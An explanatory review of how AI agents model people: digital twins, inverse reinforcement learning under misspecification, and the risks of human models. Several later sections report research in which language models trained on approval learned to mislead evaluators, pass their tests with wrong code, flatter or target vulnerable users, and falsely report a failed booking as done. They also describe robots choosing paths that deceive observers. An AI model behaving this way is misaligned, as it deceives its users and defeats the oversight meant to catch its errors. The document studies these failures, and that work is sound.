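Some researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model detailed information about a real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews this work. One well-known set of twins had an accuracy of 0.717, which was 87.7% of the ceiling set by how consistently people repeat their own answers. But when researchers tested twins of the same people on new material, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the people's real answers, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

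The two results are compatible because of how the accuracy score works:

accuracy = 1 − average error ÷ range of the scale

Suppose half of a group answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is always wrong by one point on a range of six, so it scores 0.83. But its predictions contain no information about who gave which answer. Digital twins do better than this, though their answers still tend towards the average and vary less than people's.

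### When does an agent need to predict the individual?

A model can predict a population well with little information about the people in it. John Graunt, a founder of demography, noticed in 1662 that deaths in London followed regular patterns even though nobody could predict an individual death. Insurers still depend on this. They can set a price if they know how many customers will die in a given year, even if they don't know which ones.

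For the investors, wrong predictions about individuals nearly cancelled out in the total. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of OpenAI's models, predicted trades on 26.6% of 1,239 days, close to the true figure of 24.8%. But it found only 59% of the days on which people traded, missing about 125, and wrongly predicted trades on about 148 other days.

Very different patterns of individual behaviour can also produce the same population figure. Suppose that 100 laboratory heads choose student meetings over writing 60% of the time. Each of them might vary from week to week, in which case nobody could do much better than guess "student" every time. Or 60 of them might always choose students and 40 always choose writing. Guessing "student" would still be right 60% of the time, but it would always be wrong for the same 40 people, whereas a model of each individual could be right every time.

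Even when researchers simulate specific people, improving the overall fit can make the individuals less realistic. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for 43 hours and simulated the working days of five people who were often there. Giving the simulator statistics about the order and timing of activities brought the overall pattern closest to reality, but it split people's days into too many short activities and made each person's days too similar to one another.

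The right kind of accuracy therefore depends on the task:

- **Choosing default settings** for a new calendar assistant requires knowing what most users want. The developers don't need to know who wants what, as long as people can change the settings.
- **Training an agent to work with strangers** requires a realistic range of people, including unusual ones. An average partner would be poor practice, as the Overcooked experiments with varied partners showed.
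- **Testing an agent before release** requires the right behaviour within each important group. A sales agent needs to meet customers who leave, and they have to leave for realistic reasons.
- **Acting for one person** requires individual accuracy. If the laboratory head always puts writing first, it is no help to her that most of her colleagues prefer to see students.

An agent that meets someone new has to start with what is known about the population. It can then use Bayes' rule to learn about her from her choices. Suppose that 60% of laboratory heads put students first and the rest put writing first. If a new user chose writing three times in a row, the probability that she puts students first would fall from 60% to 7%, given β = 1 and the values in the first section's example.

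A self-driving car that encounters another driver for a few seconds may not learn enough to improve much on the population estimate. A calendar assistant can learn about its user over months, so there is less reason for it to treat that user as an average laboratory head.

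## What goes wrong when the agent's model of a person is mistaken?

An agent with a mistaken model of a person can expect the wrong action, as the Overcooked planner did when it got stuck in a loop with its partner. It can also draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. The second mistake is harder to notice, because an agent can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the reason for it.

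Inverse reinforcement learning, which also underlies assistance games, infers what a person wants from what she does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The agent has to assume something about how the person chooses, usually that she is perfectly or noisily rational, and then finds the reward that would make her observed choices most probable. Knowing the reward, rather than just copying her behaviour, helps the agent to do better than she does or to act in situations where it has never seen her act.

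Suppose the laboratory head accepts a budget review for Tuesday at ten, when a student has also asked to meet her. With β = 1 and the values from the first section's example, her calendar assistant raises the probability that she puts reviews before students from 50% to 73%.

But the student's invitation went to her spam folder. She would have accepted the review whatever her priorities were, so the probability should have stayed at 50%. If the same thing happens twice more, the assistant will be 95% sure that she puts reviews first, even though none of the three acceptances is evidence of her priorities.

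*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when an agent is wrong about the options a person could choose from. In one example, a shopper cannot properly judge the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't realise this learns that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot concludes that she wants the opposite of what she wants. Other errors of this kind do less harm, so designers who are unsure of a person's options may be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if it were wrong.

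### Why behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants

The assistant would have avoided its mistake if it had known about the spam folder. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without further assumptions, an agent can't learn both what people want and how they choose just by observing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation. The agent only has to work out which reward and planner produced this behaviour.

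Suppose the laboratory head always chooses student meetings over budget reviews. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Her reward | How she chooses | What the assistant should arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R, which favours student meetings | She always takes the best option | Student meetings |
| Perverse | −R, which favours budget reviews | She always takes the worst option | Budget reviews |
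| Habitual | 0 for everything | She follows fixed habits | It makes no difference to her |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The perverse account fits her behaviour because its two reversals cancel out. If you take a realistic account of someone with many biases and reverse both the reward and the way the planner uses it, the predicted behaviour also stays the same.

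Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner's output doesn't depend on the reward. So whatever the agent decides to do, some reward fits everything the agent has seen and makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three accounts in the table are close to this minimum, because each adds only a little to a description of what she does. For example, the habitual account adds only that she wants nothing.

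A realistic account probably needs a longer program, because it has to separate what she wants from her mistakes. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their Social Security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic accounts need longer programs, but they don't prove it. Even if realistic accounts turned out to be simple, the reversed version of each would be almost as simple.

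*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts models of a person with theories in physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. Even when two models of a person predict the same behaviour, an agent acting for that person can't treat them as interchangeable, because they lead to different actions.

The agent needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

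An agent could also make an assumption about how a person's reasoning reveals her goals. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She may stay in because she wants to win money and her cards suggest that she will, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confidence suggests that he will. Her action is the same in both cases. Her reasoning could reveal which goal she has, but only if an observer knows which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

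Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on clearly specified problems, but they show that an agent cannot learn its whole model of a person from behaviour alone. Designers have to supply part of the model, and they may get that part slightly wrong.

### How much error is tolerable?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in a human model can be disastrous in theory but usually aren't in practice. They measured error by how much the model's probabilities for each action differ from the person's real ones. In their worst case, a tiny error leads to a very large mistake about the reward. But to construct this case, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the agent happened to observe.

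They then proved a more reassuring result for people whose choices respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make her switch to vanilla. Under this kind of condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The condition does not always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

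The first test used simulated people who crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value. The simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too much about immediate rewards. In both cases, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The agent had to infer the pad's position from how people flew, which was difficult because they often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An agent that assumed near-perfect flying misjudged the position, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended in a model trained on the recordings. That trained model also replaced the real players in the test, so the best version of the agent had an exact model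 of the behaviour it was interpreting, which no real agent would have.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in a reward inferred from a person's behaviour by how differently it ranks possible policies from the true reward. An error of 0 means the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and 0.5 means that the two rewards are almost unrelated. They proved that if an agent is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

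A small example shows why. Suppose the laboratory head values a benefit next week at 0.90 times the same benefit today, but the assistant thinks the figure is 0.92. She accepts an invitation to give a talk, which is worth 1 to her today and nothing later, while declining is worth 0. The assistant might instead infer that the talk costs her 91 today and brings her 100 next week:

- **At the assistant's rate**, the talk is worth −91 + 0.92 × 100 = 1, so this account explains her choice just as well as the true one.
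- **At her real rate**, the talk would be worth −91 + 0.90 × 100 = −1, so someone with these rewards should decline.

Even if the assistant had known her real rate, it could not have worked out how the talk's value was split between this week and next. But every split that fitted her behaviour would have favoured accepting the talk.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about what the person expects her actions to lead to. Suppose she is walking on a slippery floor, where a step to the right takes her straight to the right or diagonally to either side, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. She would behave the same way under both rewards. A robot that wrongly thinks the floor is not slippery will value a step to the right at 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.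 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that a wide class of human models is vulnerable to both kinds of error.

Some errors are harmless in this analysis. An agent with the wrong β makes all the values too large or too small by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. This assumes the agent has seen enough to know the person's behaviour exactly. If it has seen only a few choices, a β that is too high still makes it too sure of its conclusions. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error, while the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none.

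The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different questions. Hong and colleagues studied average errors, and in their experiments the agent had to infer only a single number. Skalse and Abate wanted a guarantee for every possible reward, including ones with huge gains and losses that almost cancel out. If the assistant knew that every part of the talk was worth between -5 and 5, its error of 0.02 in the discount rate could change the talk's value by at most 0.1, too little to reverse her preference. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some rewards might help, but warn that the designers must not rule out the true one.

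### When biases make preferences easier to infer

People's biases can sometimes reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a driver approaching slower traffic. A driver who plans far ahead behaves the same way whether she likes high or low speeds. If she plans only a short way ahead, she starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes high speeds and stays in lane if she likes low ones. An observer who knows that she plans only a short way ahead can therefore tell which speed she prefers.

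The researchers simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small, randomly generated tasks, seven of the eight made the reward easier to infer at some strength, if the agent had the right model of the bias and enough data.

An agent did much worse when its model of a person was wrong. When it treated a person with a systematic bias as noisily rational, meaning that her mistakes were random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour entirely. It did better when it knew what kind of bias she had, even if it didn't know exactly how strong the bias was. This suggests that engineers should identify the main biases in a task before trying to measure them precisely. But all the people in these tests were simulated, and a real person has several biases at once.

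### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models can predict people's choices without an explicit formula, but they can still make mistaken assumptions about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked several models from 2024 to predict choices between gambles and compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 problems.

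In this test, a perfectly rational gambler always takes the option with the higher average payout. For example, she would choose a 50% chance of $12 over a certain $5, because the gamble pays $6 on average. Many people would prefer the certain $5.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with the model's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's predictions followed the rule much less closely but were also less accurate. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had done.

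The researchers also tested inverse models. They asked language models to rank 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so they may find a model's interpretation of someone convincing even when it is wrong. Asking people whether a model seems to understand human behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether it does.

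There is less evidence about newer models. In *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, Priyadarshini reports a later study in which models also overestimated people's rationality in strategic situations. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' own economic and financial decisions. More advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally on tasks about beliefs. These results suggest that developers should check a model on each kind of decision separately, though they do not show how well models predict people.

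### How accurate does a human model need to be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so engineers need to know which errors matter. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a model by the interaction it leads to, including whether people are safe, complete the task and are satisfied. A model has to be most accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect these results.

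In the tea-making study described earlier, for instance, the robot needed a good model of how people interpret its movements. It did not need to know how people move their arms, because they could handle their own ingredients as they liked, but a robot that hands dishes to someone does need to know this.

How much a model of drivers must include depends on its use. To simulate single-lane traffic, it may be enough to give cars realistic speeds and distances. But if an autonomous car uses the model to predict the driver ahead, the model must also include late reactions and sudden braking, or the car won't be cautious enough. A model of merging probably needs much more, such as how drivers signal their intentions and make room for each other.

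Markkula and Dogar suggest that engineers start with interactions between people and ask how much they could simplify one aspect of behaviour before the outcome changed. They can then test their guess by removing that aspect from the model. Training a model on more data does not replace this step, because engineers still wouldn't know which parts of its behaviour matter for the interaction.

By this standard, a less accurate estimate can be better than a more accurate one. The threshold in the decision about the laboratory head's Friday morning was 57%, so an estimate of 65% leads to the right choice even if the true figure is 90%, but an estimate of 60% leads to the wrong choice if the true figure is 55%.

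This standard is harder to apply when the agent is inferring what someone wants. If the laboratory head never finds out about the student's invitations, she may be satisfied with an assistant that keeps accepting budget reviews. Engineers would need other evidence of her priorities to see that the interaction had gone badly.

### What can an agent do if its model may be wrong?

An agent can track how well its model predicts and become more cautious when its predictions fail. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes robots that do this by continually re-estimating β. If a person does something that was unlikely under the model, the robot lowers its estimate of β. Its predictions then spread over more possible movements, so it leaves the person more room.

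Suppose a robot expects a pedestrian to walk towards a door, and each step towards it is worth 1 more to her than a step to the side. The robot assigns a 90% probability to its model being good (β = 3) and 10% to it being useless (β = 0). It therefore predicts a 91% chance that her next step will be towards the door. If she steps to the side, the probability that the model is good falls to 46%, and after a second sidestep it falls to 7%. The robot then predicts only a 53% chance that her next step will be towards the door.

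In one of Bajcsy's examples, a pedestrian walks around a spill that is missing from the robot's model. A robot that always relies on its model stays on course and comes dangerously close to her, while one that never relies on it makes a large detour. A robot that re-estimates β, its confidence in the model, makes only a small detour.

When a model fails, the agent can also fall back on worst-case planning. Bajcsy describes a car that merges into a roundabout near a human driver. While the driver responds as expected, the car can use the space she makes for it. Otherwise, it avoids every position from which she could cause a collision. Another of Bajcsy's methods uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions, and prepares for all the others.

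This kind of monitoring only detects wrong predictions, so it misses a wrong explanation that predicts correctly. The laboratory head accepted three budget reviews, as someone who prioritises reviews would, so the assistant would have no reason to doubt its model.

The assistant could notice the problem if it kept several models of her. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that she saw all the invitations and a 20% probability that her spam folder hid every invitation from a student. After three budget reviews, the probability that she puts reviews first rises to only 70%, compared with 95% if the assistant had never considered the spam folder. The probability that the folder is hiding invitations rises from 20% to 55%. Keeping several models helps only if one of them is close to the truth, and the starting probabilities still matter when two models predict the same behaviour.

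The assistant could then ask her whether she saw the students' invitations. If she says no, it should go back to giving each priority a 50% probability, and it can fix the spam filter. An assistant with only one model would be 95% sure of her priorities and might decide that a question was not worth the interruption. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain therefore needs to account for the chance that its model is wrong.

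An agent that asks a person questions still needs a model of her to interpret the answers. She may misremember what she saw, or say what she thinks she ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of information, and carefully checking any reward an agent has learned. For example, before the calendar assistant declines a meeting for the laboratory head, it could tell her plainly what it thinks her priorities are and which choices led it to think so.

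## Does knowing how people behave make an AI system more dangerous?

Knowing how people behave can make an AI system more dangerous, because the knowledge that helps an assistant explain a decision to someone also helps it mislead them. But experiments suggest that the danger depends largely on what the system's training rewards. Language models learned to mislead people when training rewarded winning people's approval, and did so far less when it rewarded correct answers. In both cases, the models had learned about people from human writing.

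### The case for AI that does not model people

One way to avoid the danger would be to build AI that knows as little about people as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged AI safety researchers to work more on this approach. They were thinking of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has learned what people approve of. Suppose a system designs public transport for a new city, and engineers first test it on some invented cities, where its designs look good. If the system knows about transport but not about people, this is strong evidence that the designs are good. But if it has also learned which designs people approve of, it may have found some that only look good, because those are easier to produce.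 The engineers would struggle to tell, because they are relying on the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes her mark a worse guide to what she knows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 60 out of 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They approve 62 designs, of which 54 (87%) are good. If the system then learns what reviewers like, they might approve 80% of its bad designs. They would then approve 86 designs, of which 54 (63%) would be good. The designs would be no better than before, and the review would be almost useless, since 60% of the designs were good before anyone reviewed them.

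Even without a human model, a system may end up fooling its engineers if they keep fixing it until its designs pass their review. But Kumar and Garrabrant argue that these reviews create less pressure towards fooling people than a human model does, because a system can test its ideas against the model all the time.

They give several other reasons for caution:

- **Bugs in the goal.** If a bug reverses a system's goal, the result could be much worse when the goal is about people than when it is about solving puzzles. OpenAI once reversed a reward by accident while training a language model. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, and wrote it fluently.
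- **Manipulation.** A system that understands people can predict what its overseers will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a small change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.
- **Threats.** If an AI system cares about what people value, others can try to control it by threatening those things.
- **Mind crime.** A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulations "mind crime".
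- **Unexpected agents.** People pursue goals, so a system that learns to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

Mind crime and unexpected agents matter only if a model of a person is detailed enough to resemble a person, and the noisy-rationality formula clearly isn't. The argument about manipulation also depends on the kind of system. One reader of the post pointed out that a police force could train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes it will solve, and nobody would worry that the model might soon commit the perfect crime. That model has no goal and cannot act. The worry is more reasonable for a system that chooses its own actions and gains something from influencing people.

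### Can a useful system do without human models?

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that human models are hard to avoid. A transport system is for people, so even the description of the task contains information about them. And if engineers try to write down exactly what they want, they usually leave out something people care about.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more general version of this objection. A system could do an enormous number of things, and it needs information to pick out the few that people want. Suppose the calendar assistant could arrange the laboratory head's week in 1,024 ways, and only one is right. To find it, the assistant needs the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. A general rule against drastic changes might settle three of them, leaving 128 possible weeks. The other seven answers have to come from information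 about what she wants, and a system with this information already has a model of her.

Shah applied the same reasoning to safety methods that seem to avoid human models, such as limiting an AI system's side effects or confining it to a closed environment. These methods may stop a system from doing harm, but they don't make it useful. He also thought that avoiding human models was practical only if one developer was far ahead or if all developers agreed to avoid them. Otherwise, people would choose a competitor's more useful system.

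Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement in 2021 and agreed that an AI system also learns about people from human oversight. If physicists reward a system only when an experiment confirms its prediction, it learns little about physicists, but if they also judge each step of its reasoning, it can learn what they find convincing. Checking the reasoning might make the system much safer, so avoiding human models could make it less safe as well as less useful.

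How much judging the reasoning adds to the information about people depends on the task. Shah guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that it might increase this information tenfold in physics but by only 1% in sales, because sales tasks already contain so much of it.

### Physics or sales?

Both researchers thought that some tasks bring a system closer to manipulation than others, and that the tasks closer to manipulation are harder to oversee. Shah therefore favoured steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing. He saw this mostly as a decision about how to use AI, separate from technical research.

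By then, Garrabrant had a more specific reason to avoid human models. He hoped researchers would one day be able to look inside an AI system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He thought it would be much harder to tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people at all might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

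Shah and Garrabrant disagreed mainly about how well oversight would work. Both doubted that an AI system for science without human models would be enough to make advanced AI go well, but Shah thought a supervised approach was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant was not satisfied with either approach. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways people can't follow, while one that learns from people may learn to manipulate them. Because the risks differ, he wanted researchers to work on both approaches.

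Shah also thought the protection would weaken as systems became more capable. A very capable science system with goals might seek more resources, and would then have a reason to learn about the people who control those resources. It could learn quickly, and nobody would have taught it to help those people. Garrabrant agreed that avoiding human models could only be a temporary measure.

Language models have since made the proposal harder to carry out. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop human models than AI trained on human text and video. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text, so even one used for physics has learned a great deal about people. As an earlier section described, they also form estimates of their users that affect their answers.

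Having a model work on physics rather than sales can still reduce the danger. The model needs less information about any particular person, and if experiments determine whether it succeeds, it gains little by influencing anyone. But the choice of work doesn't reduce its ability to influence people. To judge how much protection that choice offers, we need to know how strongly training rewards shape the behaviour of a model that understands people.

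### What happens when training rewards approval?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers train the first model to get high scores from the second. The second model is a model of human behaviour, because it predicts what people will approve of.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their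 own tests if they wished.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward. The general reward came from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The specific reward came from people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
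| Wrong answers that people approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they were not being careless. The question-answering models had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers no longer contained contradictions.

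For programming, even a very simple model of evaluators' behaviour was enough to mislead them. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the AI model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests.

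Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's argument that approval is a poor check on a system trained to get it. But it weakens the case for their solution, because changing the reward greatly reduced the problem without removing anything the models had learned about people from human text.

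The models were small, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. Both tasks also had known answers, which made the alternative reward possible.

### How a model can learn to target a few people

An assistant that gets feedback from its own users can also learn who is easiest to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well in almost all cases at first, but soon learned to do the following:

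- When a user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, it encouraged the habit.
- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through. The user could not see the error.
- When a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When a user asked about politics, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

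All the users in these tests gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the first test with only 2% of users like this. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without these hints.

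A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, whether or not they are vulnerable. Flattery gets one from 90% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, but from only 40% of everyone else. A model that cannot tell users apart gets more approval by being honest, because flattering everyone would lower its approval to 41%. A model that can identify the vulnerable users can flatter only them and raise its approval to 60.6%. Training for approval favours this behaviour even though the gain is tiny.

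Targeting vulnerable people requires both the ability to recognise them and an incentive to exploit them. A model whose reward depended on users' health a year later would not gain from flattering anyone into a harmful habit. It could use the same ability to take more care with vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their results show what this kind of training can produce, rather than how often commercial chatbots behave like this.

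### Do people reward flattery?

Sycophancy in language models usually means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

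The researchers then had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was not. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher on how right they had been, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, when another 804 people read a single response to an imaginary conflict.

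People nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Williams and colleagues' simulated users were therefore partly realistic, because real people also reward behaviour that can harm them. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models designed to improve people's well-being, notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, and describes reports of chatbots that kept confirming the delusions of frightened users.

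Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured only inappropriate agreement, where a response should have corrected or questioned what the user said. They first looked at three large collections of human judgements that developers use to train models. People preferred the more agreeable of two responses only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

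The differences between the collections suggest that it matters whom developers ask and how. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people on a website that compares chatbots preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

### What changes when a model knows who is asking?

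Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether giving a model more information about a user makes it more sycophantic. They sent 14 language models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Sometimes they included a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message.

The user's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile changed the rate very little, so the effect came from information that fitted the user. A long conversation that revealed the user's personality also raised the rate, by about 2 percentage points, while a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

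The models received no new training in this experiment, so knowing more about the user was enough to change their behaviour. All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when they had the user's profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A model can therefore be given information about a user and hardly misuse it. The most likely explanation is that earlier training had made some models more inclined to please people than others, and the profile helped them do so.

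The researchers wrote each message to suit the fictional user, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary requests. They also tested only single responses, and an assistant that works with someone for years could have more influence.

Knowing the individual seems to matter less for political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 conversations in which language models tried to change people's views. The researchers adapted the arguments to each person in several ways, including telling the model what that person thought and why, and using personal details such as age and party. Adapting the arguments made much less difference than using a larger model or training it specifically to persuade.

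The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more checkable facts. General knowledge of how to convince people may therefore be more powerful than a profile of one person. A system could have this knowledge even if it forgot every user after each conversation, so protecting personal data would not prevent mass persuasion. But the profiles tested contained less than a personal assistant could learn from years of someone's email, so the result may not apply to such an assistant.

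### How can an agent use an observer's expectations to mislead her?

Language models can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. In planning, researchers can also design an agent to mislead people, using the same mathematics they use to make its behaviour legible. A robot can choose a path that helps an observer infer its true goal, or one that makes her more confident of the wrong goal.

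In the earlier reaching example, the robot's hand started at (0, 0) and the two possible goals were at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). The table shows four ways of reaching the goal on the right.

| The robot's aim | Where its hand passes | Probability she gives the true goal at that point | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the goal clear | (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 11% |
| Take the shortest path | (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | None |
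| Hide the goal | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 3% |
| Suggest the wrong goal | (−1.5, 2) | 0.24 | 38% |

In this case, hiding the goal takes the robot less effort than making it clear, and misleading the observer takes the most. The observer will also notice the deception once the hand turns back, though with a longer plan she might never find out.

Sreedharan and colleagues cover both kinds of behaviour in their book on explainable agents, as well as outright lies. They also discuss plans that are clear to one observer but obscure to another, which would suit a robot watched by both teammates and opponents. All of these use the agent's second-order model, its estimate of what the observer believes about it. A better second-order model helps the agent both to make itself understood and to deceive people, and only its objective determines which it does.

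An agent can also mislead someone without saying anything false. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a personal assistant could steer its user by choosing which facts to present. For example, the calendar assistant might truthfully tell the laboratory head that a funder is free only on Tuesday morning, but leave out that a student needs her help before a deadline at noon. Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

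### What can a user model give away?

A user model can contain facts that the user never meant to share, such as the wedding plans that the program in the first section could infer from someone's messages. Because that program keeps its conclusions as text, its user can read and correct them, but anyone else who gets access to the text can easily read a summary of her life. A model that exists only inside a neural network is harder for others to read, but also harder for her to check or delete.

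Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people would be much more guarded on social media if they realised how actively the platforms profile them, and describe the resulting micro-targeting as a form of manipulation. The same problem could arise with household tools that quietly begin to model their users.

An assistant can also reveal information about its user through its actions. Suppose the laboratory head has medical treatment every Thursday afternoon and doesn't want her colleagues to know. Her assistant declines every invitation for that time without mentioning her health. Another assistant starts with a 5% probability that she is having regular treatment, and assumes that someone not having treatment would decline a given Thursday invitation one time in three. By Bayes' rule, three refusals raise the probability to 59%.

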